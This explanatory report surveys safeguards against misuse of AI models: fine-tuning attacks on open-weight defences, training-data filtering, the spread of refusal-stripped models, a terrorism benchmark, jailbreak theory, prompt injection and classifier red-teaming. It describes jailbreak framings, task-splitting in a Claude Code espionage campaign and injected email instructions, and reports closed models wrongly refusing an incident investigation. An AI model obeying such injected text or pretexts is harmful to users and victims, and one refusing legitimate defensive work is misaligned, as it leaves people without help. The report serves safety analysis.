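Casper and colleagues compared inventors' claims about their defences with the results of other researchers' attacks on the same defences. The inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In the outside tests, the best defences lasted several hundred training steps.

Hossain and colleagues repeat this comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps already use thousands of examples (4,800). Some of the gap may therefore come from the units, and its true size is unclear from these two figures. Outside tests have overturned claims of resistance in individual cases, including TAR. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of the comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because two earlier groups had found that it struggled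 against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

Inventors overstate how well their defences work mainly because they try too few attacks. Small changes in the attacker's training settings can decide whether a defence holds. Suppose one combination of settings in twenty defeats a defence. Testing five combinations at random would miss all the successful ones 77 per cent of the time, and testing forty would miss them 13 per cent of the time. TamperBench's search should do better than random testing, since it uses earlier results to choose later trials.

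Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against more attacks than most researchers use, but they chose many of them early in the project and added others that broke intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a method, but it means they developed the final version against the same attacks they used to judge it. An outsider starts with the finished defence and looks for whatever it doesn't cover. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that TAR and a second defence could also fail against simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

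Some defences were also designed for weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues repeated part of their study with an attack limited to 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. A carefully tuned version of one defence, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the defences in this experiment. Another defence, CRL, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did almost nothing against harmful fine-tuning.

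Such defences may therefore be worth having on a hosted model, where the provider limits the training and screens the data, or on an open-weight model that businesses adapt in good faith. Developers cannot use them to claim that a model will stay safe when people download the weights to misuse them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests still has the knowledge it gained in training, and that knowledge has proved hard to remove afterward because many methods suppress it without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

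O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages, because running an AI classifier over hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computation. A simple program first searched every document for a list of terms that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents about biological threats. About 92 per cent of the documents passed this stage. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as too closely related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of those in the main training stage.

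The researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original set, compared with 25 per cent for chance, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version that hides the options from the model and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

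To try to teach the filtered models what they had missed, the researchers then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' scores on the threat questions unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence applied after training that scrambles the model's activations on harmful text.

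O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, the filter removed a good deal of harmless science, which they acknowledge could have effects that standard tests miss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents.

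O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues used test questions and documents that cost their developers over $200,000, and text with real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to obtain. It is unknown whether this would hold back a serious attacker.

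Filtering also works better for facts than for conduct. When other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory method, which only a few of its training documents contain, but can be rude or comply with a bad request without any special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to last when it covers a whole scientific field and fail on narrower topics. They also say that filtering gpt-oss's training data was ineffective.

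Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model may not work for computer security, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Tern's developer might be able to keep virology out of its model, but to make the model unable to write ransomware, the developer would have to remove much of what a programmer needs to encrypt files or repair a vulnerable network.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

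A model can use information it never learned if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the question came with the relevant summary. A user could get the same effect by giving the model a search tool.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped here, as the models often failed to use the supplied passage. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the passages, every combination of defences failed. The researchers also mixed false documents about biological threats into the training data, hoping the model would learn wrong answers. This had little benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned from the false documents what biology questions look like.

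How much this limit matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that knows a subject may find and combine sources better than a filtered one, just as human experts search their own field better than novices do. They know of no direct test of this in large models. The question matters for open-weight models because in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, a browser was one of the two main sources of improvement in biology.

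A developer that relies on filtering training data can claim that a model is unable to do a harmful task only if it specifies what information the model can access. The claim might hold when the model works from memory but fail when the same model can search a library of papers. Since nobody can stop people from attaching a search tool to a downloaded model, a safety claim about open weights has to cover both cases.

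### Suppressing knowledge during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one step with the gradient direction reversed, which made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents.

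The measure of resistance is the amount of medical text an attacker needs to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. The table gives the results for the largest model in the study, which has about 1 billion weights.

| Defence | Medical tokens needed (millions) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1 |
| Document filtering, with a suppression method applied after training | 0.15 | 1.5 |
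| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The advantage of suppression during training grew from threefold in a model with 113 million weights to twentyfold in the largest. The model's predictions of general text barely worsened, though its knowledge of biology, the closest neighbouring field, declined somewhat more. Even the best defence still failed after additional training equal to only 0.01 per cent of the original, which for the largest model was roughly 20 billion tokens, or about 20 per weight.

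By this measure, 100,000 tokens undid plain filtering, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. The two studies covered different fields, used different filters and model sizes, and defined recovery differently. A model may predict medical prose well once it has picked up the vocabulary and style, long before it can answer an expert's question. This would explain much of the gap, but neither study tested it. Until someone applies both measures to the same models, a claim that filtering withstands a certain number of tokens means little unless it specifies the test used.

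### Testing a model that lacks the knowledge

The TamperBench results apply only to safeguards that make a model refuse. Hossain and colleagues did not test models with filtered training data, although their software could test them, so the score above 0.74 for every model they tested is not evidence against filtering.

StrongREJECT would also be a poor test of a filtered model. Once an attacker has removed its refusals, such a model may invent a detailed and confident procedure that doesn't work, and the grader would still give it a high score for being specific and convincing. Testing whether a model lacks knowledge requires questions with known answers, like those O'Brien and colleagues used. Even these measure only factual knowledge, so a model could answer them correctly without being able to guide someone through laboratory work.

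The defence's inventors designed the attacks behind the 10,000-step figure, as TAR's inventors did for its first figures. O'Brien and colleagues accept that other attacks might recover more, and they have published their models so that others can try. Their models were also weak for their size and lacked the usual training to follow instructions. A stronger test would let outsiders choose their own training text and settings, give the altered model a search tool, and start from a filtered model as capable as the ones people download.

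## Open-weight copies that cannot be recalled

If outsiders defeat a safeguard built into an open-weight model, the developer can do little about the copies people already have. OpenAI could reverse its April 2025 update of GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own service. It cannot do the same for users' copies of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

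### What the developer gives up

A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so its developer can't see what people ask it. The developer therefore no longer knows q, the mix of requests, in the formula for r, the rate of harmful answers. Once someone alters the weights, it doesn't know h either. For anyone who leaves out the external classifiers, b is zero. A developer that can't estimate r won't notice when it rises, so it can't honestly claim "We would notice and repair it".

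A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but it cannot make anyone install them. Businesses will probably switch to the corrected version, but someone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one.

Withdrawing an open-weight model does not remove it from circulation, because other people republish the files. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) traces how altered models spread on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Some users remove a model's refusals and publish the result. A second, mostly separate group of users compresses these models by storing each weight less precisely, so that they run on ordinary computers, and publishes the compressed copies under its own accounts. Each altered model had 2.4 such copies on average, and one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 in total.

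If a host has a 90 per cent chance of finding and deleting each public copy of a model, independently of the others, a model with three public copies will disappear from the site 73 per cent of the time. A model with ten will disappear only 35 per cent of the time. Deleting the public copies does not remove copies on private computers.

A real host could do better by searching for all copies of a model at once. It could also concentrate on a few accounts, since three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but Garcia and colleagues say that copies of its 936 files still circulate.

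### How many altered models circulate

Published counts of uncensored models range from about 3,500 to more than 29,000, largely because the studies count different things. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts originals and compressed copies separately. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, searched more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face for uncensored ones.

Three later figures come from the press. A Financial Times article from May 2026, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, gives totals from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular free tool for removing refusals. The same month, the American broadcaster NPR reported Hugging Face's own listings in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News. The largest figure is from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit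 that works against terrorist activity online, and appears in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026).

| Source | Date or period | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | 11,598 | Models on Hugging Face that the study identified as uncensored |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 | Original altered models on Hugging Face |
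| Garcia and colleagues | Same period | 8,164 | Compressed copies of altered models |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Over 3,500 | Models made with his tool, by his own account |
| NPR, in WXXI News | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed on Hugging Face as "abliterated" |
| Tech Against Terrorism, in CBS News | Late September 2026 | Over 29,000 | Hugging Face repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards |

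The number of repositories can overstate the number of altered models, because one model can fill several repositories (folders of files) and a repository advertised as an altered model may not contain one. Garcia and colleagues found 17,727 candidate repositories by keyword search, but an AI classifier rejected 30 per cent of them, and only one in five was an original altered model. If the same proportion applied to the 29,000 repositories, fewer than 6,000 would be original altered models, though the two searches differed and nobody checked the classifier against human judgement. Keyword searches also miss altered models whose publishers don't advertise the changes.

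The growth in altered models is easier to establish than their total number. NPR's figure of 6,000 compares with about 600 in 2024. Garcia and colleagues found that users published about 89 original altered models per month before Weidmann's tool appeared in late 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards. The Financial Times used the tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language article on Tech Against Terrorism's findings, reports that the average time before a copy of a new model with its safeguards removed appears online fell from over 24 days in 2024 to under three.

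Download totals are only a rough measure of use, because one person or program can download a model many times. Weidmann says models made with his tool have been downloaded 13 million times. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in all. A few models account for much of that total, and the tenth most downloaded had over 2.5 million.

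A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Removing refusals can also change a model's other decisions, which matters to anyone using it as an agent. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and altered versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on identical prompts, and found that the altered versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points.

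### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism built its benchmark to test whether models would help someone prepare an attack. It published a pilot covering 27 models in July 2026 and a second edition in October. For the second edition, its researchers tested 162 models and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. They wrote just over 200 requests and posed each in three ways, as an admitted terrorist, as part of a clandestine operation and as a self-described safety researcher, for a total of 627 requests.

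A model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100. The score measures how consistently the model refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. Of the 134 models, 81 failed and two, both made by Anthropic, passed. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the other 51 gave useful advice. It also reports that all 81 failing models gave a complete answer, but under the rule CBS News quotes, some could have failed on their score alone.

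The rule is strict. If 200 of the requests concerned mass casualties, a model with only a 0.5 per cent chance of fully answering each one would still fail 63 per cent of the time. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how often models help. The rates for the different framings are more informative. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for those who said they were safety researchers.

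All 13 open-weight copies that had their safeguards removed failed the test. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 to about 3 after the alteration. CBS News says open and closed models scored similarly with their safeguards intact, while ENTER.CO says closed models did better on average. Any such difference would matter little to someone who can download a stripped copy.

The fall from 97 to 3 reflects the model's greater willingness to answer, because removing refusals adds no knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and some of its answers may be wrong or common knowledge. Tech Against Terrorism says the benchmark tests whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it.

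The July pilot came closer to measuring practical help. Tech Against Terrorism judged in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) that about a third of answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. But it graded only written answers, and people given those answers might still have failed at the task.

### Evidence of harm

Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used stripped models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Its creator, a self-described National Socialist, gave a stripped model a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. LBC claimed in its headline that extremists strip chatbots to help plan attacks, which goes well beyond this finding.

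Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of publicly known attacks and plots in which someone got practical help from AI. By July 2026 it had more than 30 cases, which the group links to more than 70 deaths. The list covers at least 11 AI tools and is not limited to altered models. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. The cases show that AI can play a part in real attacks, but they don't show that removing a model's refusals made any of them possible.

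NPR's evidence about altered models is anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. A user on a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither account shows that a crime followed.

Software built on altered models is easier to count. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Their classifier labelled 411 explicitly malicious, a category that included hacking, fraud and malware but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of roughly seven each. Most of the applications probably have few users, but one criminal with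 a working tool could still do a lot of damage.

The lack of known terrorist cases is reasonable evidence against widespread use in attacks but weak evidence against occasional use, because some cases might never come to light. Private use leaves no records with a provider, although police may find a model on a suspect's computer. If each use had an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of 58 uses had become public.

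The evidence is stronger for image models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, and researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have drawn attention to open-weight image models that people fine-tuned to make sexual images of children or of real adults. The image is itself the harm, whereas a chatbot's advice does harm only if someone follows the instructions, obtains materials and carries out an attack. A finding that terrorists rarely use altered text models therefore does not apply to these images, which even models far behind the best can produce.

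### The dispute over open release

Few people in this debate want to end open release altogether, and Tech Against Terrorism says it does not. It wants developers to test how hard it is to strip the safeguards from their models, publish the results, and release new weights first to accredited users for independent testing. This would give developers time to respond to the findings, provided no tester leaked the weights.

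Defenders of open release point to research, commercial use and independence from a few large companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that open-weight models help research and innovation. Weidmann also defends the versions stripped of their safeguards. He argues that a handful of companies should not decide what an AI may discuss, and that limiting unrestricted models to the powerful would entrench their power.

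After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but the models refused because they wrongly classified the work as an attempted attack. Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead, according to Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society. Jernite concludes that people should not equate "abliterated" (modified to remove refusals) with "harmful", because refusals can also block useful work.

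The episode shows that a model's refusals can leave defenders without help when they most need it. It is weaker evidence for the value of stripped models, because CBS News does not say that the models Hugging Face used had been altered. A provider could also solve the problem by giving verified investigators timely access to a hosted model with fewer restrictions.

Some companies now sell access to hosted models that have been stripped of their safeguards. SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models* describes one company that offers a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for security testing, arguing that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do. Critics quoted in the article warn of misuse. Unlike a downloaded copy, a hosted service has an operator that could monitor customers and cut them off.

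Critics of open release stress that it cannot be undone and that models keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. If that holds, an ability that a company now guards with classifiers and account bans could be available without those safeguards within a year. But the estimate comes from general benchmarks, so the gap in dangerous abilities may differ. The largest models also need expensive hardware. In Garcia and colleagues' data, 41 per cent of altered models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough for laptops and home computers.

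Refusals may also have protected less than chat tests suggest. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) found in a small test that unaltered Llama 3.1 models were willing to carry out most of the harmful tasks as agents, though they refused to give advice on the same tasks in a chat. Removing the refusals from such a model adds less danger than publishing its weights already has.

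### Measuring added risk

Much of the dispute turns on marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond that from existing models and other technologies. If R₁ is the expected harm with the release and R₀ the expected harm without it, the marginal risk is

ΔR = R₁ − R₀.

R₀ includes whatever people could do with a search engine, a jailbroken hosted model or an older open-weight model. Releasing a dangerous model can therefore carry little marginal risk if similar models are already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's gpt-oss study, in which rival open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss on a test of practical biological knowledge, and the best models came within five points of estimated expert performance.

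Comparing each new model only with the latest rival can hide the gradual increase in harm that Wallace and colleagues warned of. If each of 20 releases raised the expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before, every developer could call its own addition small, but the expected harm after all 20 would be about 2.7 times the original. To avoid this, a developer also has to compare its model with a fixed starting point.

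Defenders of open release can reply that withholding one developer's weights changes little if others publish theirs. Garcia and colleagues found that Chinese models accounted for 1 per cent of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed close to half. People who strip safeguards from models seem to use whatever good open-weight models are available, so if an American company withheld its weights, they might simply use another developer's. The argument is weaker for a model well ahead of every open alternative, because they would have no equal substitute.

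*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists several empirical questions on which the arguments depend, including whether access controls restrain the people who cause the most concern, and whether wide access produces security work that a single laboratory could not do. The answers may differ between models of equal ability. A model that helps thousands of software maintainers find faults has a different balance of benefit and harm from one that mainly explains how to culture a pathogen.

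A controlled trial could measure part of the added risk directly. Researchers would give untrained people a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. One group would use only a search engine, another the best stripped model already in circulation, and a third a stripped version of the model awaiting release. If the third group did no better than the second, the case that release adds little risk would be much stronger. If it did clearly better, the developer could no longer argue that the same help was already available. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar comparison of deliberately altered models with open and closed baselines, but they would test the models' capabilities rather than how people perform when using them.

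The trial would need a strong version of the altered model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers still do not know how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. A poor result might therefore mean only that the model was altered badly.

Police records could supply the missing evidence about use. When investigators seize a suspect's devices, they could record whether AI gave practical help, whether the model was hosted or downloaded, and whether someone had removed its refusals. Evidence that altered models regularly gave suspects help they could not have found elsewhere would support the critics. If most cases continued to involve ordinary hosted chatbots, that would suggest open weights add little to the present danger, at least in the crimes that police detect.

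The benefits of open release need the same scrutiny. Defenders could document cases like Hugging Face's and check whether a hosted model with verified access would have been enough. A benefit counts in favor of publishing the weights if privacy, cost or a provider's refusal ruled out the hosted model, but not if the hosted model would have been enough.

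## Loopholes used without changing the model

Someone using a hosted model cannot change its weights, but a loophole in the safeguards may let them get the same harmful result from the exact model the developer tested.

### Permitted uses, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Some harmful uses break no safeguard. Tern, the hypothetical assistant, will write a program that encrypts a folder, because many people have good reasons to encrypt their own files. A criminal can then cause harm by running the program on someone else's computer. The gap is in the rule about what Tern may do, which permits the request, so the filters are not designed to catch it.

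In a jailbreak, a safeguard does cover the request, and the user finds a wording or a series of messages that gets past it.

Prompt injection makes a model act against an innocent user by placing instructions in text the model reads. Suppose a user asks Tern to summarise the day's email, and one message contains instructions for Tern to forward private files to a stranger. Tern receives the request and the email as one long text. It has learned from training which parts to obey, but it doesn't do this reliably, just as it doesn't reliably refuse requests it should.

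People also use "prompt injection" in a wider sense. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's distinction between direct injection, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in material from a tool. Direct injection is hard to separate from jailbreaking, since the user is the attacker in both. Some published figures for "prompt injection" therefore mostly or partly measure attacks by users.

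The repair depends on the kind of loophole. A provider can close off a permitted function only by changing the rule that permits it, which also affects people who used the function honestly. It can counter jailbreaks by training the model further or improving its classifiers. It can do the same for injected instructions, and can also limit what the model may do after reading outside material, for example by requiring the user's approval before the model sends a file.

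### Grok and the espionage campaign

Around January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to sexualise photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Grok carried out many of these requests and posted the results publicly. Most users needed no trick and asked in plain words, so this was mainly a harmful use of a permitted function, photo editing.

The image edits on X do not fit that category perfectly. The worst images broke xAI's existing terms, which forbade pornographic depictions of real people, but the software failed to enforce them. Many other edits put people in revealing clothing, which the terms did not clearly cover. X first limited image generation to paying users and later said it had blocked edits of this kind. A tester looking for clever jailbreaks could have missed the problem, because the harmful requests were obvious ones.

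In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and they divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but outsiders cannot check that estimate because only Anthropic has the full records.

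Anthropic called this a jailbreak, which is accurate for the campaign as a whole, since its safeguards should have stopped an attack on 30 organisations. But a real security company might legitimately request many of the individual tasks, so judged one at a time, those tasks look more like permitted functions put to harmful use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists splitting a harmful task into innocuous parts as a known jailbreak method, and says that monitoring has trouble detecting some forms of misuse.

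A provider that checks each request separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. To catch such a campaign, it has to look for patterns across an account's activity. Anthropic's refusals failed to stop the campaign, but its monitoring eventually detected the activity. The company banned the accounts, though some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

Neither incident was a case of prompt injection, because in both the person giving the instructions was the user.

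### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation for jailbreaks and proposes two causes. One, which the paper calls competing objectives, is that developers train a model towards several goals that can conflict. The model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way.

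The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pre-training covers an enormous range of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding or a rare language without having been trained to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on both ideas and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety tests, and 317 more that they did not look at until they had finished designing the attacks. The attacks succeeded on over 96 per cent of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests. An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

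Small changes to the attacks provide better evidence for the explanation than high success rates alone. One attack used instructions about the form of the answer to make a refusal unlikely. When Wei and colleagues reversed those instructions and left the rest alone, the model gave no harmful answers to any request in the set. Another attack had the model begin its answer by agreeing, and it stopped working when the model began with a neutral greeting instead. This agrees with the later finding that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer.

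The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that many leading models now resist most of the well-known attack methods, but that people keep finding new ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the idea of mismatched generalisation with an experiment on combined attacks. It hypothesises that a model can learn to resist several techniques individually and still fail when an attacker combines them, because its safety training included nothing like the combination. If a developer knows 20 techniques, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to train against separately.

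Broader safety training should narrow the gap in coverage, but it cannot remove the conflict between helping and refusing, because developers want the model to do both. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not remove the conflict either, and may widen the gap by adding abilities that safety training doesn't cover. They conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a simple filter cannot block a harmful request written in a code that only the model can decode.

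Their account is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the specific reasons safeguards fail are not yet understood well enough. The two causes are broad enough to describe almost any successful attack after the fact, so they are more useful for designing tests than for predicting which attack will work next.

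### A theorem about behaviour that training leaves behind

A mathematical argument goes further and concludes that under certain conditions some jailbreak must always exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P is the probability the model gives to a text, P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the balance. The odds that the model is continuing as the bad source become

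[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

A prompt that the bad source would be much more likely to write therefore shifts the model towards the bad source. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence sampled from the bad source raises the logarithm of these odds by more than some fixed amount β on average. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad source's average score is at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. They then prove that some prompt of

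(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero.

Suppose α is one in a million, β is 3 and ε is 0.1. The three logarithms are 13.8, 2.3 and 1.4, so six sentences are enough. If the developer makes the bad source a million times rarer, the attacker needs 11. The number of sentences grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so even after very large improvements in training, the attacker needs only a few more sentences.

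Other defences have a similarly limited effect in the theory. If a provider has the model write 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt an attacker needs grows by ln 100 / β, or about a sentence and a half in this example. System instructions that encourage good behaviour lengthen that prompt in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals raise the odds of good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them.

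Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat, using disagreeableness as the bad behaviour. They could not extract the bad source from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original model with the copy's text. Their estimates of α and β predicted that the original model would start behaving badly after three sentences, and it did so after roughly that many. Default system instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

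The least secure assumption behind this conclusion is that the two sources stay distinguishable by a fixed amount per sentence, however long the text becomes. Any model can be written as a mixture of two sources, but the sources need not differ in this way. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, in which the difference shrinks slowly, is enough for the conclusion, though the prompts may then be longer. They leave to later work the question of whether real models divide into such sources.

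Proving that a prompt exists also does not by itself give an attacker a way to find it. The proof samples the prompt from the bad source, which an attacker using a hosted model cannot access. The experiment used a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 as a substitute, which was possible because the model's weights are public. An attacker might try the same with an open-weight model that resembles the target, but the theorem does not establish how well this would work.

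The result covers only the model's behaviour, so it does not refute a well-tested claim that Tern "cannot" write ransomware. It also does not cover classifiers around the model, which can block a long and strange prompt or the answer to it. The theorem counts against one strong form of "it will not", the claim that no input could make the model misbehave. A developer can still claim that ordinary attackers will rarely succeed, but needs measurements to support that claim.

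### How hard jailbreaking has become

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on the institute's tests of leading models since November 2023. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time an expert needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

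This is real progress, but the UK AI Security Institute says that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak is rising only for certain models and categories of request. Several hours of expert work would also deter a curious teenager more than a state or a criminal group. And an attacker has to find one only once. If they share it with 1,000 people before the provider blocks it, seven hours of work comes to about 25 seconds per person.

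Classifiers have produced some of the strongest results against jailbreaks. In Anthropic's first tests of constitutional classifiers, outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to most of the test questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version reduced the success rate of a large set of artificial jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. When Anthropic opened this version to public testing in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge within days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

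Anthropic's 2026 version of its classifiers, which adds a probe of the model's activations, costs less to run and refuses fewer harmless requests. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. These hours can't be compared with the UK Institute's, because Anthropic counts the total effort of many people of varying skill, most of whom failed, while the Institute measures how long its own experts took to succeed. Anthropic's classifiers also cover a narrow set of subjects, mainly weapons capable of mass casualties, so we can learn little from these results about fraud or harassment.

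The largest recent test of attacks that hide instructions in outside material is a public competition described in *Your AI agent can be compromised*, from the security company Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, such as email assistants and programming agents. About 3 per cent succeeded, and the rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the share that led to a harmful action was probably higher.

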